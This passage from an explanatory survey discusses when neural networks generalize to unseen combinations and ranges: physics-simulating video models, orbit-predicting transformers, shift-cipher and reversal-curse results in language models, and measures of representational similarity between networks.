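A network that designs a D-peptide for an L-protein has to combine things that almost never occur together in its training data. Researchers can test such combinations more cleanly in simulated video, where they choose exactly which objects, colors and speeds occur together. To interpret the results, we need to know when the combinations a learner has seen determine the ones it has not.

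### When familiar parts are enough

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) describes an image as *f*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*K*</sub>). Each *z*<sub>*k*</sub> is a list of numbers that describes one concept, such as the animal or the background, and the generator *f* turns these lists into a picture. The training images cover only some combinations of values. A recombination is a new picture in which each *z*<sub>*k*</sub> has a value that occurred in training, but that combination of values did not.

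Without limits on *f*, the training data cannot determine these pictures. Two generators can agree on every combination in the training set and disagree on all the others. Recombination is possible only if *f* belongs to a restricted class, in which any two generators that agree on the training combinations also agree on the new ones. The largest class that Brady and colleagues know to have this property consists of generators of the form

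*f*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*α*</sub> *c*<sub>*α*</sub> *z*<sup>*α*</sup>

- *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>) is what concept *k* contributes on its own.
- *z*<sup>*α*</sup> is a product of numbers that describe the concepts, with at most *n* factors.
- *c*<sub>*α*</sub> is the weight of that product. If *n* = 1, the second sum disappears and the concepts simply add up.

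Suppose a shop sells toys in 10 colors and 10 shapes, and each color and each shape adds a fixed amount to the price. We can then predict the prices of all 100 combinations from just 19, those of the 10 shapes in red and of cubes in the other 9 colors. For example, a blue cone costs as much as a blue cube plus a red cone minus a red cube.

It also matters which prices we know. The prices of ten toys that show each color once and each shape once determine none of the other 90, because an expensive red cube could be expensive for its color or for its shape. Even 50 prices can be too few. If five of the colors come only in five of the shapes, and the other five colors only in the other five shapes, nothing links the two groups, and the remaining 50 prices are undetermined. Knowing the price of one toy that combines a color from one group with a shape from the other would determine them all.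 Data in which camels always stand on sand is an extreme case of such missing links.

If color and shape can interact in any way, we can't predict the last toy's price from the other 99, because it might be a rare toy that collectors pay extra for. If the interaction is limited, we can still predict missing prices. Suppose the price also includes one product, a number for the color times a number for the shape. We then usually need 36 prices, which cover every shape in two colors and every color in two shapes.

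A network that generates images from separate concepts can have the required form built in. Brady and colleagues show that this is much harder for a network that infers concepts from images, because the constraint depends on what images look like outside the training set. In their experiments on synthetic images, networks that infer concepts often failed on new combinations unless they had large-scale pretraining. The video models below generate images, but nothing in their design keeps the objects in a scene separate, so they aren't guaranteed to have the required form.

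### Falling objects and balls at constant speed

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video diffusion models from scratch on videos from physics simulators. The models were transformers with 22 million to 456 million parameters that received the first one or three frames of a video and generated the rest.

Kang and colleagues tested new combinations with scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. They chose the four from eight types, such as a jar, a bar and a standing stick, which gives 70 possible sets. They kept 10 sets for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each set. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

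| Sets in training | Network | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Large | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | Large | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | Large | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | Smaller | 3% | 24% |

The 6 sets were chosen so that every pair of object types appeared together at least once. If objects affect each other only in pairs, a learner that treated the objects separately could have handled all 70 sets. But two thirds of the large network's videos of new sets looked wrong. Although the world was made of separate objects, the network needed training on the same objects in many different groups before it treated them as separate parts.

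Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data, but their experiment increased both at once, since each new set added 100,000 videos. Still, the network trained on 6 sets made few mistakes on those sets, so a lack of videos probably wasn't its main problem.

The results for speed and size were very different. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways and falling. Training speeds ranged from 1 to 4 in the simulator's units. In the tests outside the training range, balls moved at less than 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, or were smaller or larger than any in training. Kang and colleagues measured the error in the speed of the generated balls. For constant motion inside the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for a small network trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a large one trained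 on 3 million. The measurement has an error of 0.010, so the large network was almost perfect.

Outside the range, the same large network had an error of 0.427, about 35 times higher. More data did not reliably reduce the error. For a network with 90 million parameters, the error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The largest network did no better.

It's surprising that the networks failed on constant motion, which is about the simplest law there is. A ball moving at speed 5 looks like a ball moving at speed 3 to someone who moves alongside it at speed 2, and the same laws of physics hold for both observers. A network that used this symmetry could shift the faster ball to a familiar speed instead of extrapolating to a higher one. The transformers did not have the symmetry built in, and they evidently did not learn it from training on speeds from 1 to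 4. The digit classifiers in the previous section similarly failed to transfer rotation from nine digits to a tenth.

### Copying the nearest training case

When the networks made errors, they usually produced something close to a training video. Kang and colleagues trained one network on constant motion at speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, with nothing in between. When the first frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generated ball sped up or slowed down toward one of the two trained ranges. With a narrower gap, the network got most of the missing speeds right. Similarly, the cyclone forecasts from networks trained without strong storms drifted back toward the strengths in their training data.

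The collision videos used for training left out square regions of the possible pairs of starting speeds. The network handled a missing region well if training speeds surrounded it and badly if it lay outside them all. Being "inside the data" therefore predicts errors quite well when it refers to the two speeds that decide a collision, though it is almost meaningless for the pixels of a photograph. A forecaster has to know which quantities matter before checking whether a new input falls within their training range.

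Adding mirrored copies of the training videos introduced a new kind of error. Kang and colleagues trained a video model on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4. When they tested it on slower balls, the generated balls moved too fast. After they added mirrored videos, in which balls moved left, a slow ball that started out moving right sometimes turned around. The mirrored videos were physically correct, but they gave the model more cases to copy. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated the leftward videos as the closest match to the slow ball. If so, it doesn't measure closeness by velocity, since a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

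To find out what the networks do match, Kang and colleagues trained them on videos in which two attributes always occurred together. For example, every ball was red and every square was blue. When a test video began with a blue ball, the networks turned it into a blue square right after the given frames, and they turned a red square into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests. In similar tests with other pairs of attributes, the networks kept color over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

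As in the toy shop, these training sets are missing the links that would show whether an object can be red without being a ball, or a ball without being red. But no object in the training videos ever changed shape, so the videos also supported the rule that objects keep their shape, which would have given the right answer. The network instead followed the link between color and shape.

Kang and colleagues think the order of preference depends on how many pixels a change affects. Turning a ball into a square changes only a few pixels near the corners, while turning it from blue to red changes all of them. They tested this with blue balls and red rings, where turning a ring into a ball changes many pixels. The preference for color broke down, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. Replacing the part of the model that compresses the video did not change the order.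 So the networks' preferences seem to follow how much the pictures differ. This has little to do with physics, since a ball's color doesn't affect its motion.

A video model that copies its training examples can still combine them in new ways. One training set contained videos of a moving blue square with a still red ball, and videos of a red ball bouncing off a wall with a still blue square. The trained network correctly continued a video in which both objects moved. In a different test, the training videos showed collisions involving a red ball but never showed a red ball bouncing off a wall. When a collision happened near the wall, the red ball sometimes vanished from the video the network generated.

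### Orbits without the force law

Perhaps these networks failed because they learned from pixels. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, removed that possible cause by training a transformer on lists of planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an *r*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

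Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance. If it had, it should need only a little extra training to predict forces. They trained it further on forces from about 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. When they used the same program on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

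That comparison favors the model with the extra information. In the simulations, the sun is so much heavier than the planets that a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. The force on the planet depends on that mass, so its positions alone reveal little about the force. Vafa and colleagues addressed this with a control in which two bodies of similar mass orbit each other, so that their motion reveals their masses. They also gave the network two known values from each system and had it predict the rest. It still did badly, and the formula search returned *m*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>.

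The training task offers another explanation. Johannes Kepler accurately predicted planetary positions using ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them with a force. A network that keeps only what its task rewards can likewise predict a planet's next position without learning the force. Vafa and colleagues found direct signs of this in networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had merged positions that their original task did not require them to distinguish.

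### Changing gravity and checking the response

Large video models have seen far more varied footage than Kang's networks. Most tests of these models' physics measure whether a video looks plausible, which a model can achieve by always showing ordinary motion. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes one physical quantity at a time and checks whether the video changes with it. Its scenes show 20 everyday interactions, such as a sliding book that may tip a can onto a shelf. The prompt states the gravity, friction or starting speed, and gravity ranges from the Moon's 1.62 m/s² to 24 m/s².

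To measure gravity in a generated video, they simulated the scene with many values of gravity and chose the one that best matched the video's motion. On videos from the simulator itself, this method was off by 3.6%. The errors for all ten models they tested were more than ten times larger. Within a scene, the rank correlation between the requested and the measured gravity was between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. When the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, MiniMax-H3, the model with the lowest gravity error, produced a video with a gravity of 11.8 m/s².

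A model trained mostly on videos of Earth would make this mistake if it continued familiar motion regardless of the number in the prompt. It could get the answer right without training on videos of the Moon, because without air, an object dropped on the Moon falls as it would on Earth but takes about 2.5 times as long. The right video is an Earth video in slow motion. Here too, physics has a symmetry that the models apparently don't use.

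Li, Zhang and colleagues also collected 51 pairs of videos in which a change in conditions reverses the outcome. Among the pairs they could judge, the best model got both outcomes right 31% or 42% of the time, depending on how they worded the prompt. MiniMax-H3 was right about 67% to 70% of the time on single conditions near such a reversal, but it got both members of a pair right only 19% to 23% of the time. A model can score well on single cases by producing the more common outcome regardless of the conditions.

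Three of the ten models, PhysRVG, VideoGPA and PhysAlign, were versions of Wan2.2, an openly available video model, that other groups had trained further to make motion more physically realistic. PhysRVG had a lower friction error than its starting model but higher errors for gravity and speed. VideoGPA improved on gravity and friction but got worse on speed, and PhysAlign mainly improved on speed. PhysRVG also scored best of the ten models on one standard measure of picture similarity, although its objects barely moved. A video that only repeated the first frame scored better than all ten on that measure.

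*Apple-π* (2026) tests eleven models on 400 mechanics cases. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 out of 1. This score understates how well the models show motion, because it includes tasks such as writing the correct formula into the video, on which Wan2.2 scored 0.009. When it only had to show the motion, Wan2.2 scored 0.149, which is still low. Some cases chain two laws, such as a ball that rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. The evidence that chaining itself adds difficulty is mixed. Wan2.2 scored lower on these cases than on any group of single-law cases, but a version with extra training scored higher on them than on gravity or momentum alone.

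### Narrow data or a limit on learning laws?

One reply to all these failures is that the networks learned what their data and training tasks required. Kang's networks were trained on a few shapes at a few speeds, Vafa's network could predict orbits without computing forces, and ordinary video rarely shows a change in gravity. On this view, the same networks would learn the laws if they had better data.

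The best evidence for this comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling. The researchers started with six pretrained video models, none of which could produce a normal swing, and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps in earthquakes. They used the usual training loss, which measures only how well the output matches the videos, and added no term for physical laws. The models received the ceiling's motion as both video and numbers.

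A pendulum takes longer to complete each swing when it swings wide. If a small swing takes 2.01 seconds, one that reaches 60 degrees takes 2.15. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Li, Wang and colleagues released lamps from up to 60 degrees under a ceiling that did not move, a setup unlike the training videos. In the videos from five of the six models, the lamp's period lengthened approximately as it should. The models also handled new objects, and Wan2.2, the most accurate, followed the motion of new lamps up to about 17% longer than any in training.

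The five models got the period right after seeing two seconds of the true swing, but from a single frame only Wan2.2 did, in three of four runs. HunyuanVideo left the lamp frozen at 60 degrees. So a model can fail a physics test because it gets the starting situation wrong, even if it can continue the motion correctly. This doesn't explain the errors of Kang's networks in the speed tests, because they got three frames, enough to show how fast a ball was moving.

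The *PhysResponse* results also support the reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model further on 72,000 simulated videos with varied gravity, friction and speed, and its errors fell even for types of interaction left out of those videos. Adding a component that processes the numbers in the prompt directly reduced the errors again, so part of the original failure was probably in connecting those numbers to the motion.

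But much of this evidence comes from varied data, which turn extrapolation into interpolation. Kang's gap experiments show this on a small scale, since the network handled missing speeds once training speeds lay close on both sides. A model trained on gravity from 1.62 to 24 m/s² may predict well between those values and badly at 50. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, on their constant-motion videos. Its error outside the training range was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for a network trained from scratch. This is weak evidence against the reply, since the model was also worse inside the range, but it shows that pretraining on internet video doesn't automatically supply the missing rule.

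The lamp experiment comes closest to real extrapolation, and it supports a moderate version of the reply. A network can learn a law from faint traces in its data through ordinary training, but it has not been shown to apply that law far outside the range of the data. Training only on small swings and testing on large ones would show whether it can, provided the pretraining videos contained few wide swings.

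A network's design can also supply information missing from the data. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. For video models, *World Models* (2026), a survey, leaves open whether watching is enough or whether a system must act on the world and see what changes. Watching has a clear limit for gravity, at least, because video filmed on Earth contains practically one value of it. Such video is consistent with any rule about what happens at other values, just as a million photos with red corner pixels are consistent with any rule about blue ones.

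## Language models: symmetric tasks learned from asymmetric text

People write about some cases far more often than others, even when one rule covers them all, so text can be as one-sided as video filmed under a single gravity. A language model is a network that learns from a large collection of text to predict each word from the words before it. It therefore learns the regularities of the text, which may differ from those of the tasks people later give it. The two match for the months of the year, but not for simple ciphers or for facts that people usually state in one order.

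### Twelve months on a circle

The calendar has a symmetry, in that moving two months forward by the same amount doesn't change the interval between them. For example, January and April are three months apart, and so are April and July. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that text has nearly the same symmetry, since how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. From this they derived the shape that a model's representations of the months should have.

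They started with word embeddings. These are lists of numbers, one list per word, that a simple model learns only from which words appear near each other. The relevant quantity for a pair of words is

*M*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (*P*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*P*<sub>*j*</sub>) / (½(*P*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*P*<sub>*j*</sub>))

- *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how often words *i* and *j* occur close together, here within 16 words of each other.
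- *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*P*<sub>*j*</sub> is how often they would do so if the two words occurred independently.

If two months occur together twice as often as they would if they were independent, *M* is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Training adjusts each word's list of numbers until the inner product of two words' lists (the sum of the products of matching numbers) is close to *M* for that pair.

Now suppose that *M* depends only on the distance *d* between two months around the year. Any such function is a sum of waves:

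*M*(*d*) = *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> cos(30°·*d*) + *c*<sub>2</sub> cos(60°·*d*) + … + *c*<sub>6</sub> cos(180°·*d*)

For months *i* and *j*, cos(30°·(*i* − *j*)) equals cos(30°·*i*) cos(30°·*j*) + sin(30°·*i*) sin(30°·*j*). This is the inner product of two points on a circle, with month *i* at angle 30°·*i*, so the *c*<sub>1</sub> term puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. The *c*<sub>2</sub> term puts them on another circle, which they go around twice a year, and so on. The constant *c*<sub>0</sub> is the same for every pair, so it doesn't separate the months.

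In English Wikipedia, *M* falls roughly exponentially with distance. Karkada and colleagues show that the radius of circle *n* is then proportional to 1/√(1 + *σ*²π²*n*²), where *σ* measures how slowly *M* falls, in units of half a year. The formula is exact for a large number of evenly spaced words. With *σ* = 1, the first circle has about 1.9 times the radius of the second. Plotting the embeddings along their two strongest directions should therefore show a circle, and adding the third should bend it into a saddle.

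They checked this on embeddings trained on 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and on the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. In both, the months formed a circle in calendar order. The theory also predicted the relative sizes of the waves in the word embeddings, though usually not their absolute scale.

The measured geometry differed from the theory's predictions where the text was not symmetric. "May" is also a verb, which pulled its embedding off the circle, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main directions. In Gemma, this distortion faded from layer to layer once the prompt made clear that the word was a month. For historical years, which don't repeat, the theory predicts an open curve. The measured curve had kinks at the two world wars, which a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles cover.

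Karkada and colleagues also removed the direct evidence by setting every month-to-month value of *M* to what it would be for unrelated words. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still put the months on a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore comes from the seasons, which affect much of the vocabulary, and doesn't depend on the few sentences that list months together.

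A model with such a circle could find the month five months after November by a rotation that works the same way from any starting month. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models do this kind of computation, but their own experiments test only the geometry, not the models' answers.

### Decoding a cipher with a shift of 12

A shift cipher also uses a circle, made of the 26 letters of the alphabet. The sender moves each letter forward a fixed number of places, wrapping from Z to A, and the reader moves it back. In an example from *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), CAT with a shift of 3 becomes FDW. A shift of 13 gives PNG, and a shift of 12 gives OMF.

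To decode PNG, we replace the letters with their positions in the alphabet, 16, 14 and 7, and subtract 13 from each to get 3, 1 and −6. Adding 26 to the negative number gives 20, and letters 3, 1 and 20 spell CAT. To decode OMF, we subtract 12 from 15, 13 and 6 and get the same three numbers, and in principle no shift is harder than another.

In text, though, a few shifts are much more common than the rest. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle hints and spoilers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimated from a large collection of web text that this shift is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2 and more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12. They predicted that language models would do best on the common shifts. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, 100 encoded news sentences for each shift, along with the size of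 the shift and a worked example.

| Shift | Use in text | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simplest illustration of the cipher | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 2% |
| 3 | Famous because Julius Caesar used it | 76% |
| 13 | Hiding hints and spoilers | About 50% |
| Each of the other 21 | Rare | Under 3% |

A shift of 2 lies between two shifts that GPT-4 mostly got right, so difficulty can't explain its 2% accuracy there. Moving from one shift to another is a change along a symmetry, and the explanation predicts success on such changes if the network uses the symmetry, which GPT-4 evidently did not.

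The frequencies predicted which shifts would work but not how they ranked, since the most common shift, 13, came third. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from the collection they counted. Their sorting test gives cleaner evidence. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% of the time in reverse. Ascending and descending order come up about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% of the time in descending order.

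Accuracy also depended on what the hidden message was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences, but only 13% of sentences made by replacing some words with unlikely ones and then shuffling the order. The cipher treats both kinds in the same way. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given the coded text is proportional to

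P(coded text | answer) · P(answer)

A perfect decoder gives the first factor a value of zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor doesn't matter. An imperfect decoder gives some wrong answers a value above zero, so the second factor can change the result. Suppose the coded letters are 20 times as probable if the word is "owl" as if it is "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable at that point in the sentence. Then "own" comes out 50 times as probable as "owl". GPT-4 made this mistake on a sentence about people building "a bridge of their owl". On a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes wrote famous quotations instead, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

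### The same test on a reasoning model

GPT-4 had to answer immediately, but in September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model also trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. This additional training used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

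On ordinary sentences, o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13. It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. GPT-4 had scored 3% and 76%, respectively. Reasoning plausibly helps by turning a rare task into a series of common ones. Finding a letter's position, subtracting a number and converting back are all familiar operations. Only their combination with the number 12 is unusual, so an unfamiliar shift becomes a recombination in the sense used earlier.

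The asymmetry remained. To reach equal accuracy, o1 wrote far more intermediate text for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13. On less probable sentences, its accuracy was again higher for 13. When McCoy and colleagues made the lists harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 also sorted them less accurately into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Equal scores on the easy versions may therefore have hidden a difference that appears once a model starts to make mistakes.

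The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable ones, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4, so the gap was no smaller. McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model still produces its intermediate steps by predicting probable text, and if it chooses between several lines of reasoning, it may favor the one that ends in a more plausible sentence. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* had already found probability effects in models that answered step by step.

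McCoy and colleagues suggest that running a computer program might remove these effects, but they did not test it. A short program that takes the shift as a number works the same way for all 25 shifts and contains nothing that would change "owl" to "own". A model could still make mistakes when it copies the message into the program or reports the result.

### Facts learned in one direction

If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models learn the second statement from the first. They invented facts about fictitious celebrities, so that the facts could not have appeared in earlier training data, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. The paraphrases always put the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

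| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on facts stated with the name first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the list. The training data also included other facts in both orders, from which the model could have learned that facts are reversible. Those examples did not help, and neither did larger models, more data or a different model family.

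GPT-4 showed a similar pattern for real people. When Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named 79% of them. When they named one of those parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. People write much more online about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and they usually mention him first. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, although Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

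*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inference. For example, "a dog is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a dog. The correct test of reversal uses the inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

The training objective may explain why models fail even on valid reversals. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes each word more probable given the words before it, so it raises the probability of the description given the name but doesn't train the model to produce the name given the description. Berglund and colleagues tentatively propose a version of this explanation, in which training adds information about the description to the model's representation of the name but not the other way around.

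When the fact was in the prompt, the same GPT-3 models answered the reversed question correctly in 97% to 100% of cases, at every size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The model then doesn't need to retrieve the fact from its parameters. Its attention layers can connect the description in the question to the same description a few words earlier and copy the name beside it. Ordinary documents often give a fact in one order and return to it in the other, so next-word prediction rewards this kind of copying, and the model can apply it to new names.

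### Which asymmetries remained by 2026

If the curse comes from what the model has to predict, changing the prediction task should weaken it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forward and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved accuracy on reversal tasks. They also argue that more ordinary text will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare however much text there is. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to break the curse in ordinary next-word models by changing only the training data.

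A better score on reversal doesn't show that a model has learned a single fact it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods improved reversal only if the training made the model predict the name itself. The model's internal activity suggested that it had stored the two directions as separate entries. On this evidence, the methods supply the missing half of the data, but the model still hasn't learned that identity is symmetric.

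Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, changed how a model used its stored facts without changing the facts themselves. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that could already reason at length, on facts that were not in its original training data. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to search its own knowledge in writing before it answered. To test whether the skill carried over, they also gave it a separate set of new facts, with no reinforcement learning on those.

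The results depended on whether a chain of forward steps led to the answer. If a model has learned that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, it can write down both facts in order and conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On such questions, reasoning did about as well as putting all the facts in the prompt. The benefit extended to the separate set of facts. A rival method, which added inferred statements to the training data, did no better than plain training on facts that had no such statements added.

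For a pure reversal, no such chain exists. The model can only guess a name, recall what it knows about that person, check whether the description fits, and try another name if it doesn't. This replaces one backward lookup with many forward ones. Accuracy rose well above chance but stayed far below its level with the facts in the prompt, because the model often checked its guesses incorrectly. The method also depends on the model guessing the right name at some point, so Chaudhry and colleagues had to train it to produce the invented names at random.

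Frequency effects also persist in models trained only to predict the next word. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether such models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the words are common and when they are rare. Whether a sentence is grammatical mostly doesn't depend on how common its words are. By one of the paper's two scoring methods, average accuracy across seven models fell by about 15 points with rare words on one passive construction but hardly changed on causative sentences. Rare words therefore don't cause a general loss of grammatical ability, and the size of their effect depends on the construction.

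### Forecasts that hold for one way of training

In 2023, the frequencies in text correctly predicted that models would fail on a shift of 2 and on facts that appear in only one order. Results from larger models seemed to confirm that the problem would last. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the common shifts but stayed near zero on the rare ones, and the reversal results were flat from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest. Someone extending those trends would have predicted that o1 would also fail on a shift of 12.

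The forecasts depended on the unstated assumption that models would learn mainly by predicting the next word and then answer immediately. McCoy and colleagues limited their 2023 analysis to next-word prediction and said that a complete analysis would have to include later stages of training. After testing o1, they concluded that forecasts must account for every kind of training a model has received.

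Reasoning training should remove most of the gap between common and rare cases when familiar steps lead to the answer, as with a rare cipher or a chain of facts, though the model will need more computation. The gap should shrink less in cases like a pure reversal, where familiar steps don't lead to the answer. A search tool could close even that gap by finding a document that states the fact in either order and adding it to the prompt. Models could already reverse facts stated in the prompt in 2023.

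## Do separately trained models arrive at the same representations?

The months of the year form a circle in simple word embeddings and also in Gemma 2 2B, a far more complex model. Karkada and colleagues traced both circles to the same seasonal pattern in text. If such patterns generally shape what networks learn, networks with different designs and training data should encode the same things in similar ways. The similarity should also grow as networks improve, because better networks have learned more of the patterns in their data.

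Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, naming it after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a more basic reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes it as the claim that as neural networks grow, their representations become more similar, even between image and text networks, and converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

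One argument for the hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) quotes and tests this argument. A network that only has to tell living things from objects can treat all animals alike. If it also has to predict size and whether the animal flies, it must distinguish a mouse, a horse and a sparrow, and so must any other network with the same tasks. This is a good reason to expect the networks to draw the same distinctions, but it gives less reason to expect the distance between the representations of a mouse and a horse to be the same in each network. Most of the later dispute is about this difference between sharing distinctions and sharing distances.

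### Measuring similarity with five items

To compare two networks' representations, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network arranges them. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one network may use more numbers per input than the other, and the third number in one has no connection to the third in the other. Suppose three networks each represent five things, using a single number for each thing.

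| Item | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Horse | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Bus | 21 | 21 | 25 |

Nearest-neighbor overlap is the fraction of each item's *k* closest items that are the same in both networks, averaged over all items. With *k* = 1, A and B have the same nearest neighbor only for the car and the bus, so their overlap is 0.4. In B, for example, the cat's nearest neighbor is the horse rather than the dog. A and C have the same nearest neighbor for all five items, so their overlap is 1.

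Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole tables of similarities. It first subtracts each network's average, which turns A's numbers into −9, −8, −6, 11 and 12. The similarity of two items is then the product of their numbers, or the inner product if each item has a longer list. In A, the cat and the dog have a similarity of 72, and the cat and the bus have −108. If *K* and *L* are two networks' tables of similarities, then

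CKA = Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub>*L*<sub>*ij*</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub>² · Σ *L*<sub>*ij*</sub>²)

The sums run over all pairs of items, and the result is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. The CKA is 0.98 for A and B and 0.25 for A and C, which is the opposite of the ranking by neighbors. Network B keeps the large gap between animals and vehicles but mixes up the animals. Network C keeps every nearest neighbor but puts the horse far from everything else.

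Even unrelated networks score above zero on both measures, on average. If we shuffle C's numbers among the five items, the expected overlap with A is 0.25, since each item has four possible neighbors. The expected CKA is also 0.25, so C's actual CKA of 0.25 is no better than chance.

### Subtracting the similarity that arises by chance

Gröger and colleagues showed that chance levels can produce a false trend in similarity scores. For neighbor overlap with *n* inputs, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the size of the network. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, it is about 1%. For CKA, the chance level depends on the width, which is the number of values in each representation. Gröger and colleagues' result for independent noise implies that two networks that output pure noise, with *d* equally variable numbers per input, have a CKA of about *d*/(*n* + *d*). In their comparisons,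 *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8, so pure noise would score from about 0.16 to about 0.89. Real representations vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers these figures, but wider networks still tend to score higher even when their representations are no more similar.

Depth adds to the problem. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be above the highest of 144.

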